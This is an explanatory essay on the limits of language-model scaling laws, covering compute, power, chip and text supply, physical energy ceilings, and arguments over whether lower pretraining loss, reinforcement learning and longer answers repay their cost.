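| 1.50 | 0.059 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| 1.00 | 0.029 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.20 |

The three predictions are within 0.01 nats of each other after one more order of magnitude, but the highest and lowest differ by more than 0.6 nats after 24 orders of magnitude. The curvature of past data helps choose between the rows only if the formula is right.

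In the first row, the power law holds exactly over all 24 orders of magnitude. The reducible loss falls nearly 20,000-fold, but the total loss falls by only 0.16 nats, or 8 percent. Four fifths of that drop comes in the first four orders. After eight orders, the reducible loss is 0.006 nats, so an error of that size in the estimated floor would make it impossible to tell whether the law still held.

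The table below sets out where each account puts the end of the power law in reducible loss.

| Account | Source of the exponent | Evidence | Predicted end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Intrinsic dimension of the data (4/d in model size) | Good for artificial functions, weak for language | Noise hides the gains, or the model has to explore more dimensions |
| Quantization | How quickly skills become rarer | Good for an artificial task, very imprecise for language | When the skills run out, at an unknown point |
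| Hierarchical data | How information divides between levels of detail | Power-law spectra in natural data, but no predicted exponent | When the data have no finer structure or the patterns are too faint to learn |
| Hilberg's hypothesis | How quickly new facts become rarer | Compression of large text collections, in tension with Chinchilla's exponents | None, if there are always new facts |
| Random walks | Partly sampling error, otherwise unknown | Clean power laws in small experiments | No prediction, though the graph has only about 100,000 transitions |
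| Superposition, depth and softmax | Network design (1/3 in model size and data, 1/6 in compute) | Close fit to the Chinchilla runs | None at any finite scale, while features greatly outnumber dimensions |

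## How many more orders of magnitude can be supplied

Even if neither the data nor the network ever ends the power law, people can follow it only as far as they can supply compute. The largest training run with a public estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) puts the run at nearly 10^27 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimates, about twice as much as Grok 4.

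Public reports on the hardware support this figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that it lasted 90 to 120 days. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the total comes to between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic may have reached the same scale, since *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Claude Mythos also took about 10^27 FLOP. Starting from 10^27, another 24 orders of magnitude would mean a run of 10^51 FLOP.

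### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude above Astra. Epoch AI separately estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow.

| Input | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Orders above 10^27 |
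|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3.5 to 5.0 |

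The power estimate starts from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and networking, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more time. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3's, or roughly 6 GW. The largest aluminium smelters use about 1 GW.

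The same run needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory could get about a fifth of world production, so manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. In 2024, forecasters expected Nvidia to ship at most two million H100s that year. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and memory production limited the supply. The silicon was not scarce, since two million H100s would use only about 5 percent of the capacity of the production line that makes them.

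Latency limits the size of a training run because each step has to finish before the next begins. More chips can process a larger batch at each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples barely help. Suppose a developer spreads a run across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each step needs two trips round the loop, which take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run allows about 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens a step, that is 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a similar limit. Epoch AI concluded that power would probably run short first and chips next.

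### What companies have built since

The trend has held so far. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 gives 8 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026, and Astra used slightly more. A 2022 projection by Epoch AI was too low. The upper end of its range for the largest training run of 2025 was 10^26.1 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 10^26.7.

Some existing data centres already reach the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $35 billion. Nine months of 16-bit training there, at 40 percent of peak speed, would use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is now larger. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

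Epoch AI's Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month by the end of 2027. In nine months, the site could then supply about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more than Astra. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3-fold a year after that, a site able to supply 2 × 10^29 FLOP in nine months would open in spring 2029, and the run could finish around the start of 2030. This assumes that one company gives a whole site to a single run for nine months.

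Runs are unlikely to get much longer than that, because a developer who waits for better chips and methods can overtake one who started too early. Epoch AI expects run lengths to stop growing in about 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so further growth will depend more heavily on chips.

Chips look less scarce than they did in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google-designed TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one supplier would deliver 20 million in two and a half years. But total AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, its share of world capacity rises by about half annually, which can continue only while the share is small. The share can still rise, because Epoch AI estimates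 that all of OpenAI's work used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Electricity projections also leave room for a 6 GW run. In its latest *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projects that under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). This implies about 44 GW of additional continuous power for AI, and the run would take about a seventh of it. However, the agency also warns that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and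 power equipment limit growth. Epoch AI had identified nearly the same bottlenecks in 2024. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support.

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year. Infobae's figures for Nvidia's server racks imply that Astra's 100,000 chips draw about 0.3 GW. If training runs stayed the same length, four doublings would raise the power draw to nearly 5 GW in 2030, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

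Money may run short sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion. The whole industry now spends close to $1 trillion a year on capital investment in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies are on course to spend more on investment than they take in by the end of 2026. Two more orders of magnitude by about 2030 therefore look feasible, but growth should slow after that unless AI greatly enlarges the economy that pays for it.

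### How much text a larger run needs

With C ≈ 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so C ≈ 0.3·D² and

D ≈ √(C/0.3)

A thousandfold increase in compute needs about 32 times as much data. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Multiple of the indexed web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.12 |
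| 2 × 10^29 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1.6 |
| 10^30 | 91 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion | 3.7 |
| 10^33 | 2.9 quadrillion | 58 quadrillion | 115 |
| 10^51 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 10^11 |

One pass over the whole web provides enough data for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, 1.9 orders of magnitude above Astra. The stock of text could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if only existing collections are counted, which would lower the limit to 0.5 orders above Astra, or as large as 3,000 trillion if private text is included, which would raise it to 3.4. Epoch AI expects the web to grow by half by 2030, which would add about a third of an order. Developers who train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run reach the limit sooner, because using four times as many tokens per parameter doubles the number of tokens needed for the same compute.

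Pictures and video could roughly double the stock of training data. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and the most compact encodings turn an image into the equivalent of about 22 text tokens. That gives about 400 trillion tokens. Other plausible encodings range from 2 to 290 tokens per image, which is the main reason Epoch AI's range for data is so wide. Training on video may also do little to improve a model's loss on text.

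The effect of a text shortage depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of unlimited size trained once on 500 trillion tokens would have a loss less than 0.01 nats above the floor, so more text would barely lower it. Under Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, every tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by another 20 percent.

### Using the same text again

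Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh data that repeated data is worth:

D′ = U·[1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Four passes over a dataset are worth 3.7 times the original data, almost as much as four fresh datasets of the same size. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times the data, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Repetition doesn't change the exponent for data, but the effective amount of data stops growing, so the loss flattens however much compute a developer adds.

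Four passes over the indexed web would be equivalent to 1.9 quadrillion fresh tokens, just enough for a compute-optimal run of 10^30 FLOP. Unlimited passes would be equivalent to 8.2 quadrillion, which is enough for 2 × 10^31 FLOP but only a seventh of what a run of 10^33 FLOP needs. The web is hundreds of times larger than any dataset in the experiments, so the value of late passes at that scale is a guess.

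*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Konwoo Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied how low the loss can go when compute is unlimited but data is limited. With only 200 million training tokens, larger models eventually overfitted, getting better at the training text but worse at new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The loss then fell with model size with an exponent of about 1, much steeper than Chinchilla's 0.35, but toward a floor of 3.43 nats set by the small dataset.

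Training several larger models separately and averaging their predictions lowered that floor to 3.17 nats. The ordinary method would need 5.2 times as much data to match this. Fits for larger datasets predict a similar saving, so averaging larger models appears to multiply the effective amount of data without improving the exponent. Combined with unlimited repetition, a 5.2-fold saving would make the web's text sufficient for about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, or 5.7 orders of magnitude above Astra. This estimate is generous because it combines results from very different scales.

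### Text that models write

Synthetic data has no limit on quantity, but it can lack the rare patterns on which the power law may depend. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, works this out for data in which the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−b). If the generator leaves out every pattern rarer than the k-th, a model trained on T of its examples has an error of roughly

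T^(−(b−1)/b) + k^(−(b−1))

The exponent in T is the usual one, but the second term does not shrink as T grows. If b is 1.125 and the generator covers a million patterns, about 18 percent of the reducible loss remains no matter how much of its output is used for training. Adding real text lets the error fall again after a plateau, at a rate set by the supply of real text.

Experiments with rephrased text have given better results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary text, and training only on generated textbooks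 gave a higher loss in many subjects. Rephrasing makes existing text more useful, but it still requires a supply of original text.

A generator can add something new when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can run generated code against tests, or check a proof, and keep only what passes. Epoch AI estimates what this might cost if a developer used one model to write the data for a successor with ten times its training compute:

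1. A compute-optimal successor has √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. Training it takes 6 × 3.2 = 19 operations per token for each parameter in the generator.
2. Writing a token normally takes two operations per parameter. Step-by-step reasoning raises the quality of the output to roughly that of a model with ten times the training compute, but costs ten times as much, or 20 operations.
3. Generation therefore costs about as much as training, and the total doubles.

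Doubling compute uses only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is little if it removes the data limit. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. But Epoch AI knew of no case where generating training data this way had succeeded in pretraining at the largest scale, and imperfect checking of the data could make the gains level off. Getting better at problems with checkable answers may also do little to reduce the loss on ordinary human text.

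### Energy and the limits of physics

The number of chips and power stations can keep growing for decades, so the long-term ceiling depends on how much energy each operation needs and how much energy is available. Training Astra at 0.3 GW for about 105 days would have used 2.6 × 10^15 joules, or 0.7 terawatt-hours. For 10^27 operations, that is 2.6 × 10^(−12) joules per operation.

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

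k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly as they overwrite old results. An operation that erased only one bit could use nine orders of magnitude less energy than Astra's did, but the circuits that multiply numbers erase far more than one.

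In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made a more realistic estimate for CMOS, the kind of silicon chip that nearly all computers use. They put the limit at about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, 4.1 orders of magnitude more efficient than Astra's training. Some of that gain comes from using less precise numbers. Energy efficiency has improved by about 28 percent a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit in the 2060s.

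Each year the world generates about 1.1 × 10^20 joules of electricity, and 5.5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight reach the Earth. Multiplying either figure by the number of operations per joule gives the largest run possible in one year with that energy. The table shows how many orders of magnitude above 10^27 FLOP this limit lies for each combination of energy supply and efficiency.

| Energy source for one year | Astra's efficiency | Limit of silicon chips | One bit erased per operation |
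|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's electricity | 4.6 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth | 7.3 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 9.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| The Sun's entire output | 18.7 | 22.8 | 27.6 |

Another 24 orders of magnitude are therefore out of reach on Earth for any computer that erases bits at room temperature. Even if each operation erased only one bit, at Landauer's minimum energy, a run of 10^51 FLOP would use as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 500,000 years. The minimum is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer to 3 kelvin, near the temperature of deep space, would reduce it by a factor of 100 and add only two orders of magnitude. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the minimum, but nobody has built one that could train a large model.

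A more sensible long-run ceiling is about 11 more orders of magnitude, which assumes silicon chips at their efficiency limit, powered by 1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. This would take nearly 90 times as much energy as people now use for everything. If the energy came from nuclear fusion instead of sunlight, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 1 °C.

Simple extrapolation reaches these limits within decades. Fourfold growth every year would cover 24 orders of magnitude by 2066. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which its researchers did not intend as a prediction, assumes that growth slows, but the largest run still reaches 10^32.4 FLOP in 2040 and 10^35.3 in 2050. If efficiency keeps improving by 28 percent a year, the 2040 run would use about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates in a year, and the 2050 run would use 11 times the current annual total.

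Text is scarcer than energy for the same increase in compute. A compute-optimal run nine orders of magnitude larger than Astra would need about 3,700 times as many tokens as the indexed web contains.

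## Whether a lower loss is worth its price

Developers can probably increase training compute another hundredfold by about 2030. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that would lower the loss by about a fifth. Customers pay for what a language model can do, so the expense makes sense only if the lower loss lets the model do much more.

### The case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* that the published scaling laws are evidence of bad scaling. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely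 above 3.

Ord's verdict stays the same when better methods are included. He uses estimates that compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, the loss then falls by 12 percent a year and halves in about five and a half years, by which time the largest run uses 2,300 times as much compute. Progress is therefore fast each year but still slow relative to the resources used. Ord says that better methods only lower the constant in front of the law, but the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers is a counterexample.

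Coveney and Succi (2025), who specialize in computer simulation, make a similar case in *The wall confronting large language models* by comparing language models with their field's methods. They take 0.1 as a generous exponent for language models. The table adds Kaplan's exponent for compute.

| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order grid, one dimension | 2 | 1.4× | 3.2× |
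| Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 0.5 | 4× | 100× |
| Language model, generous estimate | 0.1 | 1,024× | 10^10× |
| Language model, Kaplan's compute law | 0.05 | 10^6× | 10^20× |

Coveney and Succi conclude that no reasonable amount of scaling will make language models reliable enough for science. A 10^20-fold increase in compute is far beyond the factor of about 10^11 that silicon chips could supply on Earth.

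The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly acknowledge. A grid method's exponent shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and a text of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A grid method would need 100th-order accuracy to reach an exponent of 0.1 there, which is unimaginable. Language models therefore scale remarkably well for such a hard problem, even though they scale badly by the standards of easy ones.

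Critics also objected that loss isn't an error that anyone expects to reach zero. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor makes the returns worse. With a floor E, the exponent that describes the total loss L at any given point is

α·(L − E)/L

The exponent for the total loss L shrinks as L approaches the irreducible loss E. The corrected formula has α = 0.178 and E = 1.82, and gives L = 1.98 at Chinchilla's compute, so the exponent for the total loss there is only 0.014. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 3 percent, compared with 11 percent under Kaplan's law.

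The arithmetic is right, but the floor it includes is the irreducible loss of text rather than a failing of the model. An error floor in a numerical method does mean that something is broken. By the same formula, halving only the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

How to measure accuracy is also a choice. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, Ord's accuracy doubles, but the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between falls from about 400 to 20. By Kaplan's law, increasing compute from one petaflop-day to ten lowers the loss by 0.29 nats per token, which makes a typical 100-token passage about four trillion times more probable. These figures all describe the same kind of improvement, so judging whether it is large requires looking at what the models can do.

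### Abilities that came with lower losses

Jakub Pachocki's answer, in the November 2026 post in which OpenAI published its losses, is that small falls have repeatedly brought new abilities.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
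| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Loss fell by only 23 percent between models that could converse fluently and models that could produce new mathematics. Whether the next window of loss is affordable depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. Without better methods, getting there from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would take about 5 to 10 times the compute if the exponent is 0.05 and there is no floor, or roughly 50 to 340 times if the exponent is 0.12 and the floor is 0.6.

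A small fall in loss might matter because, as Branwen argued, an important skill may barely affect the average. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1 percent to 90 percent on those tokens, the average loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats.

Small differences in the error rate per step also matter more on long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that errs on 5 percent of steps finishes it 0.6 percent of the time. At an error rate of 2 percent it succeeds 13 percent of the time, and at 0.5 percent it succeeds 61 percent of the time. The longest task that a model can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step, so doubling that length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to a loss that scales as compute to the power −0.05, halving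 it would still take about a million times as much compute.

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and he says it was not clear in advance that they would appear at these values. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, but it doesn't specify a testable ability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the list shows causation, since nearly everything about the models was improving over the same years.

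### The same loss with different scores

A better test compares models with similar losses. Jared Kaplan did this in his reply to Pachocki, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score.

The index borrows a method from exam design, which assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Software estimates all three from a large table of results. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. On a given benchmark, equal increases in c multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If ten points raise a model from 20 to 50 percent, the next ten raise it to 80 percent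 and the ten after that to 94. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 and Faisal both report the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
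| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with a higher one. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging pretraining, because neither had the long reasoning training. GPT-4.5's loss was 3 percent lower and its score was 10 points higher, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Some of those points probably came from nine months of other improvements, but the small fall in loss still seems to have brought a noticeable gain in ability.

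Pachocki could also reply that o1 and o3 owe their scores to the earlier fall in loss. In his account, pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out, and reasoning training became worthwhile only because GPT-4 could already reason a little. Comparing the four models can't settle this, since none of them combines reasoning training with a much higher loss, but it does show that finished models can't be ranked by loss alone.

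Loss and benchmark scores have also diverged over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster, as Cotra and colleagues calculated, but nostalgebraist sees no speed-up in the company's scores other than the one in 2024. The 2026 data cover less than a year, and an index built from benchmarks may miss the mathematical results that impressed Pachocki.

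### Forecasting a benchmark

Even without reasoning training, turning a forecast of loss into a forecast of a benchmark score is difficult. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explain one cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a study of five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation of a score step by step:

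1. The model gives a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The logarithm of this probability follows compute closely.
2. The test compares that probability with those of the wrong answers on offer, so the result now depends on them too.
3. The test marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

The relation with compute gets weaker at each step from the loss to the score. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the best wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. To predict the score, a developer would have to know how the probability of every wrong answer changes with scale, and the loss contains very little information about that.

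In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked how often a model's loss can be used to forecast its performance on specific tasks. Performance on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) in an existing collection of results improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different text, could alter the trend completely. Average performance over many tasks is more predictable than performance on a single task, because some irregularities cancel out.

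Later results are more encouraging. In December 2025, researchers at Apple reported that they could skip the loss and forecast accuracy directly from compute. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they found that

−ln(accuracy) ≈ A·C^(−α)

on several popular benchmarks. If accuracy is 50 percent, the left side is 0.69. Halving it gives an accuracy of 71 percent, and halving it again gives 84. This method extrapolated better than forecasting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy, because errors in the two stages compound. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, which is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below GPT-6 Astra.

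In February 2026, another group used thousands of results from published models to estimate the best score that developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. These scores followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Curves fitted to older models mostly held for newer ones, so scaling is more regular than Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39 percent suggests. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the best score at a given amount of compute kept rising. Developers have concentrated much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics.

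### Returns to reinforcement learning

A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which puts the information in one pretraining token at no more than about 16 bits. That limit falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and it keeps falling as the model learns more.

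A right-or-wrong verdict on a model's attempt carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. If the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. But one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about spelling.

In 2025, Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to try to measure the returns to reinforcement learning. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. The training line was about half as steep, so the same gain took about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Other researchers had estimated that a thousandfold increase in answering compute helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Ord therefore estimated that matching either would take about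 a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning.

This estimate is rough because it relies heavily on one company's charts and a single kind of contest. The early gains could still have been worth their cost, since reinforcement learning started from such a small base that developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. At that pace, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the rest of training within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of a few months.

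The most careful public measurements come from Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). They fitted the share of problems that a model solves, R, with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway between the two, and B sets the steepness. If R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent and B is 1, the model solves 24 percent of the problems at a tenth of C_mid, 40 percent at C_mid, 56 percent at ten times C_mid and 59.6 percent at a hundred times C_mid.

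Near its middle, such a curve looks like a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so a short record like o1's can't show where the curve will flatten. Well past the middle, the gap to the ceiling A shrinks as a power law with exponent B. A developer who needs a score above A can't reach it by adding compute, however large B is.

Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a run to forecast the rest, and the forecast remained accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many design choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. A larger pretrained model also had a higher ceiling, which supports Pachocki's view that the two kinds of training work together. But even at 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 GPU-hours is less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

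### Returns to longer answers

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Such reasoning doesn't lower the pretraining loss, as Pachocki acknowledges, but it greatly increases what a model can do.

Repeated attempts can produce a power law of their own, for reasons that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk). That falls exponentially. But a benchmark contains problems with many different values of p. If the number of problems with success rates near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the average failure rate falls as

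k^(−b)

The chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, and the average over problems follows a power law, as with the directions in the quadratic model of training. If the exponent b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the failures. The power law stops holding once the model has solved every problem it has some chance of solving. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the law is useful only where someone can recognise the right answer, as with a proof or a program that must pass tests.

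A developer pays for pretraining once but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. Spending a thousand times more on an answer might make sense for an important proof but would not make sense for a recipe.

The long pretraining record gives no assurance that the curves for reinforcement learning and repeated attempts will continue. Reinforcement learning depends on a supply of suitable problems and reliable grading, and repeated attempts depend on how many problems are nearly impossible for a particular model. Neither factor affected the trend that Kaplan and colleagues measured across eight orders of magnitude. Likewise, a ceiling on a mathematics score would not mean that pretraining loss had stopped falling.

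### When poor returns are still worth buying

Ord concedes that financial returns may scale much better than technical measures. The largest developers could afford runs thousands of times larger than earlier experiments, and a system that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $10 billion, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the model's value by five.

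| Compute | Cost ($ billion) | Value ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10× | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 100× | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| 1,000× | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 10,000× | 10,000 | 6,250 | −3,750 |

Value per dollar falls with each tenfold increase in spending, but total profit keeps growing for three orders of magnitude before the next increase loses trillions of dollars. If value grew more than tenfold at each step, larger runs would always be worth their cost. The scaling law doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth.

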